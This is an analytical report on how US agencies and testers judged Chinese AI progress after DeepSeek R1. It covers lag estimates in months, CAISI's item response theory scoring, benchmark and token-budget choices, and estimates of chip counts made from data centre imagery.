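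By June 2025 the US government claimed to know a lot about DeepSeek. A senior official said the company was aiding Chinese military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get chips that American rules barred from China (The Japan Times (2025)). Claims this specific suggest secret collection or good trade data. The government may have had some of the material before R1, or it may have started looking in earnest only after the market fell. The same report described a growing belief in Washington that DeepSeek's abilities might have been exaggerated. That could be true of the company's statements about its costs and chips, but it is harder to argue that R1's performance was exaggerated, because the model is open-weight.

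No public record shows that an agency warned of DeepSeek before January 2025, though any warning would probably have been classified.

### Collecting, understanding and warning

An agency can miss a development like R1 because it never gathers the facts, misjudges what they mean, or judges them correctly but fails to tell anyone who could act. These failures need different remedies, but critics of the agencies have tended not to distinguish between them.

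A shortage of facts seems the least likely explanation for most of what happened, because so much was public. Perhaps nobody in the agencies read it, which is easy to believe given the shortage of analysts that Hannas and Chang complained of. The Cipher Brief's suggestion that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following Chinese AI policy looks like hindsight. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, which runs China's largest scheme for reimbursing model developers for the compute they buy, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. But Alibaba is based there too, and an analyst who started from the city's subsidies would have had a long list of companies and no particular reason to pick DeepSeek.

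Secret collection on DeepSeek would have been difficult. Goodrich describes the company as an outlier with no strong connection to the government and a staff mostly educated in China. Sources in the ministries would therefore have been even less useful than usual, and fewer of DeepSeek's engineers would have had former classmates or colleagues in America. Collection may have become easier since then. Goodrich also expected the Communist Party to watch the company closely once it was famous, and foreign agencies can try to steal whatever officials collect on it.

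The evidence for a failure of understanding is stronger. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) told the same House committee as Allen that DeepSeek caught Washington off guard even though its research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. He compared this to 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than officials had thought China could produce. In his view, the government lacked people able to judge foreign models for themselves, so its first reaction to R1 depended on DeepSeek's own account of the model.

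Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, wanted a dedicated team, perhaps at NIST, to predict what unreleased models could do. It would use papers, code and other indirect signs, along with what the intelligence agencies and American developers knew. He thought the team would need people who had worked on the largest models. They are often in their twenties and almost all work outside government, whereas the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45. Fist was making a case for new federal programmes, but the Pentagon security teams who did not recognise Chinese code fit his description of a government short of technical expertise.

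Allen gives an older example from his conversations with government sources. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, officials assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip that complied. Nvidia instead slowed down chips it had already made and sold them legally in China for about a year. Officials realised by December 2022 that the controls would not work as intended, but they did not close the gap until October 2023. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on chips of this kind.

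Buchanan has given the fullest first-hand account of the problem. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the government's ability to understand emerging technologies was "nascent" but had improved during his four years in government. He said some leaders had understood the issue, including David Cohen at the CIA and Avril Haines at ODNI. But he thought the agencies needed a change as large as the one early in the Cold War, when the United States created new agencies to launch spy satellites and find out what the Soviets were doing in space. His answer was about AI in general, and he has never worked in an intelligence agency. He was, however, one of the people the agencies were supposed to inform, and "nascent" is a modest description of their ability three months after the President had signed a national security memorandum on AI.

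Even a perfect technical judgement would not have predicted the stock market panic of 27 January. Allen and Fist both put DeepSeek's models level with the best American ones of mid-2024, which is impressive but not alarming. Allen thought the press coverage was disproportionate, and that some of the excitement came from users of free chatbots seeing a model write out its reasoning for the first time. Goodrich called the panic among investors mostly a misunderstanding. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, collected the views of fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations that week, and they were still divided over how much the release had changed. One of them, Rush Doshi, sorted commentators into "downplayers" and "hypers". An analyst who wrote in December that a Chinese company was about to match the previous summer's American models at low cost would have been correct, but would not have prepared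 anybody for a $600 billion fall in one company's shares. The agencies may have failed if their task was to foresee a Chinese model, but it is hard to see who could have foreseen the panic.

The failure to warn is the hardest of the three to establish. The Cipher Brief infers from senior officials' surprise that the agencies did not go beyond initial research and tell them what DeepSeek had accomplished. But the officials could also have been surprised because they ignored a report. V3 appeared in the last weeks of one administration and R1 on the first day of the next, so a December report would have reached people about to leave. Buchanan, speaking of the October 2024 memorandum and those who had worked on it, said "then we were all out by January".

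The Cipher Brief is more persuasive about why analysts might have been unable to put together a warning. Analysts need a series of approvals before they can approach an American company, because the agencies treat such contact as a form of intelligence collection. This made it especially hard to ask the people who could best judge how quickly o1 could be copied. OpenAI gave officials its estimate in 2024, but it is unclear whether anyone compared it with what analysts knew about Chinese laboratories. The Cipher Brief also recommends that the agencies regularly assess emerging technologies and brief Congress and the public on them every year. Such assessments might not have helped the agencies spot DeepSeek, but they would put the agencies' expectations on record so that people could check them later.

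### Did 2026 go better?

By 2026 the companies involved were well known in Washington. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, had drawn wide interest with its open-weight model Kimi K2 in July 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through thousands of accounts. It was still unclear how quickly these companies were advancing.

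Over the weekend of 20–21 June 2026, a new open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, excited American technologists. The model, GLM-5.2, seemed to match some of the leading American models at long, independent tasks. On Monday 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning that AI would soon make cyberattacks far more dangerous. "The timeline is not years, it is months", the agencies wrote. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported the two events together.

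This was the kind of advance public warning that critics had found missing in the case of DeepSeek, but the quoted passages are about cyber defence. In them, the agencies tell boards and executives to make sure that their controls will work in a real incident, and don't mention China. They could have written the same passages if GLM-5.2 had never existed, since an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, was by most accounts the most dangerous at hacking.

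The link to China comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column published the same week. Unnamed officials told its reporters that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped to explain the urgency of the warning. The column then says that China and Japan "have gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". The claim matters because it concerns the agencies' own expectations, not those of politicians or investors. But the reporters don't attribute it to an official or a document, and they don't say what the agencies had anticipated, or when. The earlier phrase "officials tell us" may be meant to cover it, but readers cannot check those officials' agencies or motives.

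The Japanese example also makes the claim harder to interpret. Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, switches between publicly available models, including those of American laboratories. An agency that expected Japan to be far from training a comparable model itself could have been right. Without the earlier forecast, we also can't tell whether the agencies were wrong about China by a month or by a year, and ODNI's public assessment in March 2026 gave no figure for China's lag. I would therefore treat the column as a sign that some officials felt events were moving faster than they had expected, not as evidence of a measured error.

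Others in Washington sounded more relaxed that month. Trump said America was beating China "by a lot", and David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it was arrogant for Americans to assume they had the best models, since the Chinese might be keeping very good ones private. Others told Axios that China still lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier.

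Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, as Xi Jinping was speaking at China's main AI conference. On 18 July Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the conventional wisdom had put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind, and that the gap was now approaching "a matter of weeks" (Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). If he was right, Sacks's estimate was out of date in little more than a month. But Fedasiuk was comparing released models, and Sacks may have been thinking of models that American companies had not yet released. Analysts quoted by Semafor also thought that K3 had narrowed the American lead and shown the limits of chip controls. A Bloomberg columnist saw it as a "gift" to American AI companies, who could use it to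 argue against regulation, which is a reason to treat the more dramatic reactions with some care.

It is unclear whether the agencies expected K3. The public judgements came from analysts and journalists, and no insider has given an account of it like Katrina Mulligan's of R1. There is some reason to doubt that the agencies had become better at judging such models since R1. Buchanan told ChinaTalk he feared that the government's understanding of AI was getting worse, because the intelligence agencies had lost some of the people he thought sharpest on it. The firing of Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, particularly troubled him. The CIA's recruiting may make up for some of these losses, but that will take years, whereas GLM-5.2 and K3 came out within a month of each other.

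## How many months is China behind, and why do the estimates disagree?

In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington could hear that China was six to nine months behind in AI, or only a few weeks. The government's testing body, CAISI (2026), had estimated in May that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the American frontier, and it explained its method in enough detail for outsiders to follow. Understanding that method makes the other estimates easier to judge. Nearly all of them compare only publicly released models and don't correct for unreleased ones.

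### How CAISI turns test scores into a date

DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model in April 2026, so CAISI could run it on rented servers without going through the company. CAISI used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models) covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

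CAISI reached that conclusion using item response theory, a technique from educational testing, because the nine benchmarks differ too much in difficulty for a simple average of the percentages to work well. Examiners use the technique when many students have answered many questions and nobody knows in advance which questions are hard. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. A question is hard if strong students tend to get it wrong, and a student is strong if she gets hard questions right. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

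Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI fitted the capabilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, gave each field equal weight, and converted the capabilities into points similar to chess ratings.

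On this scale, 200 points mean three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds. (Three is a rounded figure. At ten times the odds for 400 points, which is how CAISI later described the scale, the answer is about 14.)

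If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro succeeds 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed nearly 60 per cent of the time. But if V4 Pro already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach only about 99 per cent. The same gap in ability therefore produces a much smaller difference in scores on easy tasks. The suite included three mathematics competitions on which both models scored 96 per cent or more, so these did little to separate them.

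CAISI converts the gap in scores into months by plotting each model's score against its release date. For each country, it keeps only the models that beat everything that country had released before, and fits a straight line through them. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how far back one has to go to find an American model with the Chinese model's score. For V4 Pro, that model is GPT-5, released in August 2025.

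V4 Pro's score has a reported error of plus or minus 28 points at 95 per cent confidence. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier gained 460 points in the next eight months, or nearly 60 a month. It gained about 33 a month over the slower stretch from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 999 and came out in February 2026. At these rates, the statistical error equals between half a month and one month of progress.

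The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, so changing the tests moved the estimated lag by six months.

### What the other estimates measure

DeepSeek put its lag at three to six months, though its scores might have supported a smaller gap. The same month, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed" and that their models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). Sacks's estimate of six to nine months followed in June.

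The British government's measure is narrower, since UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July, tested only hacking and compared open-weight models with closed ones. Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, had given a similar range in June, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier given a range of four to eight months, based on other people's data.

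CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, applied the May method to a newer Chinese model. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The longest public series comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single index. By its count, every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

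The autumn estimates point in opposite directions. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote on 5 October that the gap had narrowed to a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Later that autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicted that the gap would widen, because the United States was cutting off Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad and American developers were making distillation harder.

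| Date | Estimate from | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, combined index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | Stanford, in Business Today | Best American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro, judged by the company | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro, nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
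| June 2026 | Sacks, in Axios | The American lead in general | 6 to 9 months |
| June 2026 | Strait, in Figueiredo | Open-weight models and the frontier | 5 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, hacking only | "Significantly below" the best; no figure in months |
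| 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, combined index | 4 months on average |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | Best scores on one benchmark, LiveBench | 3 per cent |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
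| Autumn 2026 | Tom's Hardware | A projection | Up to 9 months |

The two percentages suggest near parity, while most of the figures in months fall between four and eight. The nine-month figure at the bottom is a forecast of what tighter restrictions might do.

### Public tests and held-out tests

Before releasing a model, a developer may train it on problems similar to those in a public benchmark, or the benchmark's problems and solutions may end up in the training data by accident. Testers therefore want some tasks that developers have not seen. CAISI's suite had two such benchmarks. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. A few outside parties may have seen that part. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Its tasks require a model to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language.

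V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, against 81 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench it scored 44 against 78. V4 Pro's lower score on PortBench is only weak evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model for the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had almost the same scores, 73 and 41. Perhaps both developers tuned for the public test, or perhaps PortBench is harder and shows differences that SWE-Bench no longer can. The lower score is, however, good evidence that the public test understated the gap.

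Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 also differed from CAISI's results. The company placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it at about 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8, and found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can't check a private test. In May CAISI had not yet published its detailed description of PortBench, and a critic could suspect that the agency had chosen tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI partly addressed this concern by committing to its suite before it saw any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark, which suggests that it was running the model properly. Neither step shows that the nine benchmarks are a fair sample of what matters.

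Moonshot's own tests of Kimi K3 show how much the choice of benchmarks can flatter a model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted the results on the 35 benchmarks the company published. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those results alone would suggest that K3 is close to the American frontier.

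### Which skill

CAISI uses a simple form of item response theory that gives each model a single capability score across all fields. One score doesn't describe V4 Pro very well. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions and on one of the two science benchmarks. Tests in those fields alone would have put it about two months behind. On the hacking benchmark it scored 32 per cent against 46 for Opus 4.6, and only matched GPT-5.4 mini. (CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.) The eight-month estimate averages fields with very different lags, so it would change if CAISI gave mathematics or hacking more weight.

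Two government agencies that measured the same skill got much closer results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it six months behind, but matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, which puts it four months behind. UK AISI ran its own set of 70 short hacking tasks and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, at every difficulty level from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience.

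The lag grew when UK AISI gave the models longer tasks. In its simulated networks, called cyber ranges, a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when new.

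Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw this as part of a wider pattern. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) wrote that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes lack a little of the "generalization magic juice" of closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so he is not a neutral judge. UK AISI was more careful, treating the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

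The sharpest disagreement about skill was over Kimi K3. On 17 July, Axios declared in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that America's "commanding lead" was gone. It relied largely on Arena, which ranks models through blind comparisons. K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or program that users see.

Six days later UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent and the best American models averaged 76 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never did. On The Last Ones, K3 reached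 step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

The joint report gives no lag in months, but an earlier result allows a rough lower limit. In July, CAISI reported that GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 41 per cent on ExploitBench. K3 scored 32, so it was probably more than three months behind on this skill. The comparison isn't exact, because GLM-5.2 scored 21 in the July report and 24 in the joint one. K3's overall hacking score also rests on ExploitBench alone, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider margin of error. K3 may well have been very good at building web pages but months behind at breaking into browsers. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation for the weak hacking results.

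### Open against closed, China against America

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, without regard to country. In practice this has been close to comparing China with the United States because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. But the two comparisons can give different results. Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max only as an online service, so a test of open-weight models would have missed it, although in late 2025 it had the highest Chinese score in Epoch AI's index by a tiny margin. And if an American company released the best open-weight model, the lag of open models would shrink without any Chinese progress.

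Timing also affects the estimates. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July but planned to release the weights only by 27 July. UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as the others once the weights were out, so its range of four to seven months leaves out the strongest Chinese model that month. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 before the weights were public, but they ran fewer tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

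CAISI also ran its capability tests on American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. CAISI's method is right for judging what American companies can build, but it overstates the American lead in what an ordinary hacker can use, because UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting an attack.

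### Points, percentages and months

Even when everyone agrees on the scores, the lag in months depends on how one counts. CAISI compared V4 Pro with a model released eight months earlier, so its count starts when America reached that level. Epoch AI starts counting when America moved past that level. For any day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds when the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal.

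If a Chinese model had exactly matched GPT-5 in late April 2026, it would have been eight months behind, counting from GPT-5's release. Under Epoch AI's rule, it would have been about five months behind, because the rule counts from the next clear American improvement in Epoch's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025. This three-month difference comes entirely from the definition, and it is larger than the two-month lead that the committee in AI 2027 argues about.

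Small choices within a definition can also change the estimate. In mid-December 2025, the best Chinese model on the index, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, just under 1.5 points below the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3, from April. Under the one-point rule, China had not caught up with o3 and was eight months behind. If Epoch AI had treated scores within 1.5 points as equal, the lag would have been two or three months shorter.

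Statistical noise is also a bigger problem here than it was for CAISI. The confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers almost a year of American progress. Four other Chinese models scored about 145 around the same time, and the scores together are better evidence than any one of them.

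The same index can also show a small lag in months and a large one in points. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain should take nearly seven months, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are about 8 points apart, came out eight months apart. The three figures differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big American release, an open-weight model is many points behind the new leader, but the best American model may have been no better than it only a short time earlier. Someone worried about a rival copying today's capabilities would want the lag in months, which measures how recently the United States was where its rival is now. The lag in points measures how much better American models have become since then, so it is more useful for comparing the two sides'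 current tools.

Percentage gaps are the least informative estimates, because when most models do well on a test, their scores are close even if the gap on harder work is large. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. V4 Pro was only 3 per cent behind GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics competitions in CAISI's suite, but CAISI still put it eight months behind overall. Lea reported that the LiveBench gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year and 9 per cent in May. The narrowing could be due to Chinese progress, or partly to the strongest models running out of room to improve on the test. The Business Times also noted that only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with parity.

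Another problem with comparing ratings by percentage is that the scale's zero is arbitrary. V4 Pro's rating of 800 is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI had added 1000 points to every model's rating, V4 Pro would be 20 per cent behind, but the odds on every task would be the same.

Estimates of the gap can also shift when an index changes its tests. In the autumn, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. But it had recently changed its method, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on some of the benchmarks it added, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of the apparent widening may therefore come from the new tests.

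### Token budgets

Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and a tester has to decide how many to allow. A model that reasons at length, or makes many false starts, can run out before it finishes. CAISI gave each model one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and its hacking benchmark, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. The weighting counts the tokens a model writes at full value and those it reads at a fraction. CAISI gave every model the same budgets to make the models comparable, but this still favours models that use fewer tokens.

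The most specific technical criticism of the government tests is that Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens, so it may have reached the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones while it was still making progress. At least one outside tester, using a private set of tasks, rated GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.6 at security research and attributed the model's weak results on the ranges to a tendency to deteriorate over very long sessions. If that is right, the ranges measured a real weakness, but a skilled operator could work around it by splitting up the job.

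UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not adapt its methods to each one. It also reran its short-task test on a larger set of 96 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens each, and the Chinese models still matched the same American ones. The rerun addresses that concern well for the short tasks, but it doesn't cover the ranges, where K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and the best American models did so in six or seven.

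CAISI did adapt its testing somewhat to Chinese models. It ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower.

The same number of tokens also costs different amounts with different models. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run on a range with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and put the price at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help with steps that the model completes occasionally, though not with steps it can never complete. A test that fixed the budget in dollars rather than tokens would probably show a shorter lag, at least for DeepSeek.

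### Who is doing the estimating

Chinese developers want the lag to look small because they are selling their models. American developers want customers to believe that American models are ahead, but a close Chinese rival can also be useful to them, as the Bloomberg columnist noted about K3.

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also writes the export rules for chips, so a finding that China is far behind might reflect well on the department. The tone of CAISI's evaluations could lend some support to a suspicion of bias. In September 2025, it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek under a headline about "shortcomings and risks" and reported that the models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, it described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

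The numbers are harder to explain as bias. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months in May to six in July, and on hacking it agreed with UK AISI, which has no American export policy to defend. UK AISI does have a reason to stress a short lag, since it uses the figure to urge companies to strengthen their defences before dangerous capabilities spread. The two bodies work together, so their agreement isn't fully independent. But they reached the same answer for GLM-5.2 despite having incentives to err in different directions.

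David Sacks has been less consistent. A few weeks after giving the United States a lead of six to nine months, he called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to The Next Web (2026). He placed it roughly level with GPT-5.5. Within a week of that report, CAISI found it level with GPT-5.2, which was four months older than GPT-5.5. When K3 came out, he used it to argue for "permissionless innovation", which he had championed for years, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He favored light regulation both when he estimated a lead of six to nine months and when he saw near parity, so we can infer little from his policy about which estimate he believed.

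In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that the public debate has drifted away from the measurements. She notes that evaluations kept showing Chinese models months behind over the previous year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning. She thinks people treat China's electricity supply, its engineers and its wide use of AI as if they were evidence about the frontier. This seems right about much of the commentary, but it does not explain why careful testers also disagree.

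Commentators soon used the autumn estimates to argue about export controls. For Lea, the 3 per cent gap cast doubt on the usefulness of American chip restrictions, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the figure in the Chinese state press. Tom's Hardware treated its nine-month estimate as a sign that the restrictions were beginning to work. The two figures come from different tests in different units, and one of them is a forecast. Measuring the effect of the restrictions would require running the same held-out tests on Chinese models from before and after the rules changed, and even then better defences against distillation could account for some of the difference.

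## Can a rival's chips and data centres be counted from outside?

The dispute over whether export controls are working would be easier to settle if outsiders knew how many chips Chinese developers have. Outsiders have a better chance of learning this than almost anything else about a rival's AI, because the chips that train a frontier model sit in large buildings and can draw as much electricity as a town. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which cooling equipment has to carry out of the building.

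Few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory AI chips need), and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. When finished servers cross borders, customs officers on both sides record them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on these records, estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. *AI 2027* gives China a similar share, 12 per cent, in mid-2026.

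### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the fullest public account of how to estimate the number of chips in a data centre. Epoch's analysts look for three things that warehouses and factories rarely have together: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. They then estimate the chip count from the cooling equipment.

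Analysts estimated the cooling capacity of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, by counting its cooling towers and fans. It had seven towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Epoch AI had fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, and the model gave a total of 210.5 megawatts for the building. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies 211.7 megawatts under the industry convention that three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling.

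The second step estimates IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself uses:

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI doesn't give the overhead for Omaha, but the cooling capacity must be more than the IT power and less than the site's total power. Epoch AI assumes that Google's sites draw 1.2 times their IT power at peak, so the building's IT power should be between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

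The third step divides this by the power that each chip accounts for:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the equipment that connects the servers. As an illustration, if the Omaha building were full of 1,000-watt chips, each would account for 1.74 kilowatts, and the building would have room for 100,000 to 120,000 of them. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site holds, it infers them from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

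Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the comparison favours the model. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but can house tens of thousands of chips.

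American sites are easier to assess because local governments often publish permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. Analysts judged a building to be operating when they saw parked cars outside and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in the images. By August 2026 they counted three working buildings with 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

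The estimate depends on the type of chip, which Epoch AI had to infer. If Horinger held H100s, which draw about 1.3 kilowatts each with their servers, 170 megawatts would power about 130,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 because it believes the site uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which need more power for the same computation. The estimate also relies on a published figure for how full the racks in the area are (about 76 per cent) and a local government notice about a fourth building, and China could stop publishing both kinds of information.

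### DeepSeek's chips and DeepSeek's bill

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, at $5.576 million. The run took just under 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The cost assumes a rental price of roughly $2 per GPU-hour, which DeepSeek didn't necessarily pay, since it used chips it already had. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

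Outside estimates are far larger. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s (a weaker chip for the Chinese market) on order. According to TechSpot, the total was around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes all three types. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost $944 million.

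Both sets of figures may be right, because they measure different things. DeepSeek gave what it would have cost to rent the chips for a single successful run. SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of owning and running everything, including chips used for failed experiments, serving users and trading by High-Flyer, the hedge fund that shares them. The V3 run used about 4 per cent of 50,000 chips. If all 50,000 had been as fast as H800s and free to work on it, they could have done the same computing in under two and a half days.

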